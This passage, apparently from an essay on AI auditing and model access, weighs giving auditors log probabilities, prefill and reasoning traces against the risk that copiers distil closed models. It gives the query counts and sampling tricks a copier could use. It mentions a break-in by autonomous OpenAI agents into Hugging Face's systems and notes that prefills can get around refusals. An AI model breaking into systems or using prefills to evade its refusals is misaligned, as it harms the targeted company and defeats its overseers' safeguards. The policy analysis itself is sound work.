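Outsiders can face tight limits even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a break-in by autonomous OpenAI agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report.

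### Options between full access and none

A provider could give sensitive features only to verified users. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators and put log probabilities and sampling controls in the middle one. Companies worry about leaks and the staff time outside access takes, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with accounts that expire automatically, activity logs, nondisclosure agreements and APIs that keep the weights on the company's servers. Anthropic already limits its Mythos models to approved participants, though for cybersecurity rather than audits.

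A verified user who turned out to be a copier could send every query the theorem needs, so the provider would also want a quota. Goyal and colleagues' audit used at most 3,000 queries per language model, while the digit-string example in the previous section needed 15 billion draws. A quota of one million queries would allow an audit like theirs and stop the copier almost immediately.

It wouldn't protect everything, since a few thousand queries with full logits would still reveal the network's width. Charnock and colleagues also list raw reasoning under black-box access, their shallowest category, yet complete reasoning traces may be more useful to a distiller than log probabilities. Access that seems limited to an auditor can therefore still be very useful to a copier.

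Another option is to return fewer or less precise probabilities. The probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens are enough for most classification, but a copier can't use them to simulate a logit oracle without logit bias. Letting callers choose which labels to score would be riskier, because a copier could recreate the logit oracle by asking about five new tokens in each request, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 in 20,000 requests.

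Rounding would have to preserve the differences customers care about. The log probabilities of 0.96 and 0.999 both round to zero at one decimal. Their log odds, which compare the chance of an answer with the chance of all others, stay distinct at 3.2 and 6.9. For a token with probability 0.31, rounding the log odds would change the probability by at most about 0.011, which is fine for sorting claims but over 200 times the copier's allowance for a 1,000-token text. The copier could still estimate probabilities by counting samples, so rounding removes a shortcut but doesn't affect Liu and Moitra's guarantee.

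A provider could also bring back prefill for short or approved strings. Allowing an opening bracket would meet the Japanese developer's need, and a copier would learn only what follows an opening bracket. If the provider allowed any five tokens on a model that doesn't reason first, a copier could choose the first five tokens of a reply freely and sample the sixth. To sample what follows a longer prefix, it would have to generate many replies and discard those that don't match the rest of the prefix. For a 20-token prefix in which each token has a 50% chance, it would need about 33,000 attempts instead of about a million, and each further token would still double the number.

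Short prefills are of little use to safety researchers, who may need to prefill several paragraphs of bad behavior. Providers also have a reason to be careful with short prefills, because one that gets around unnecessary refusals could presumably get around necessary ones too.

Open-weight models avoid the conflict, since researchers can choose any prefix, read every logit and inspect the internal layers without giving anyone access to a closed model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can evaluate them independently, while competition is making other companies more restrictive. But results on one model may not hold for another. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, an auditor who saw only the text reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Researchers can develop a test on open models, but someone still has to run it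 on the closed model that people use.
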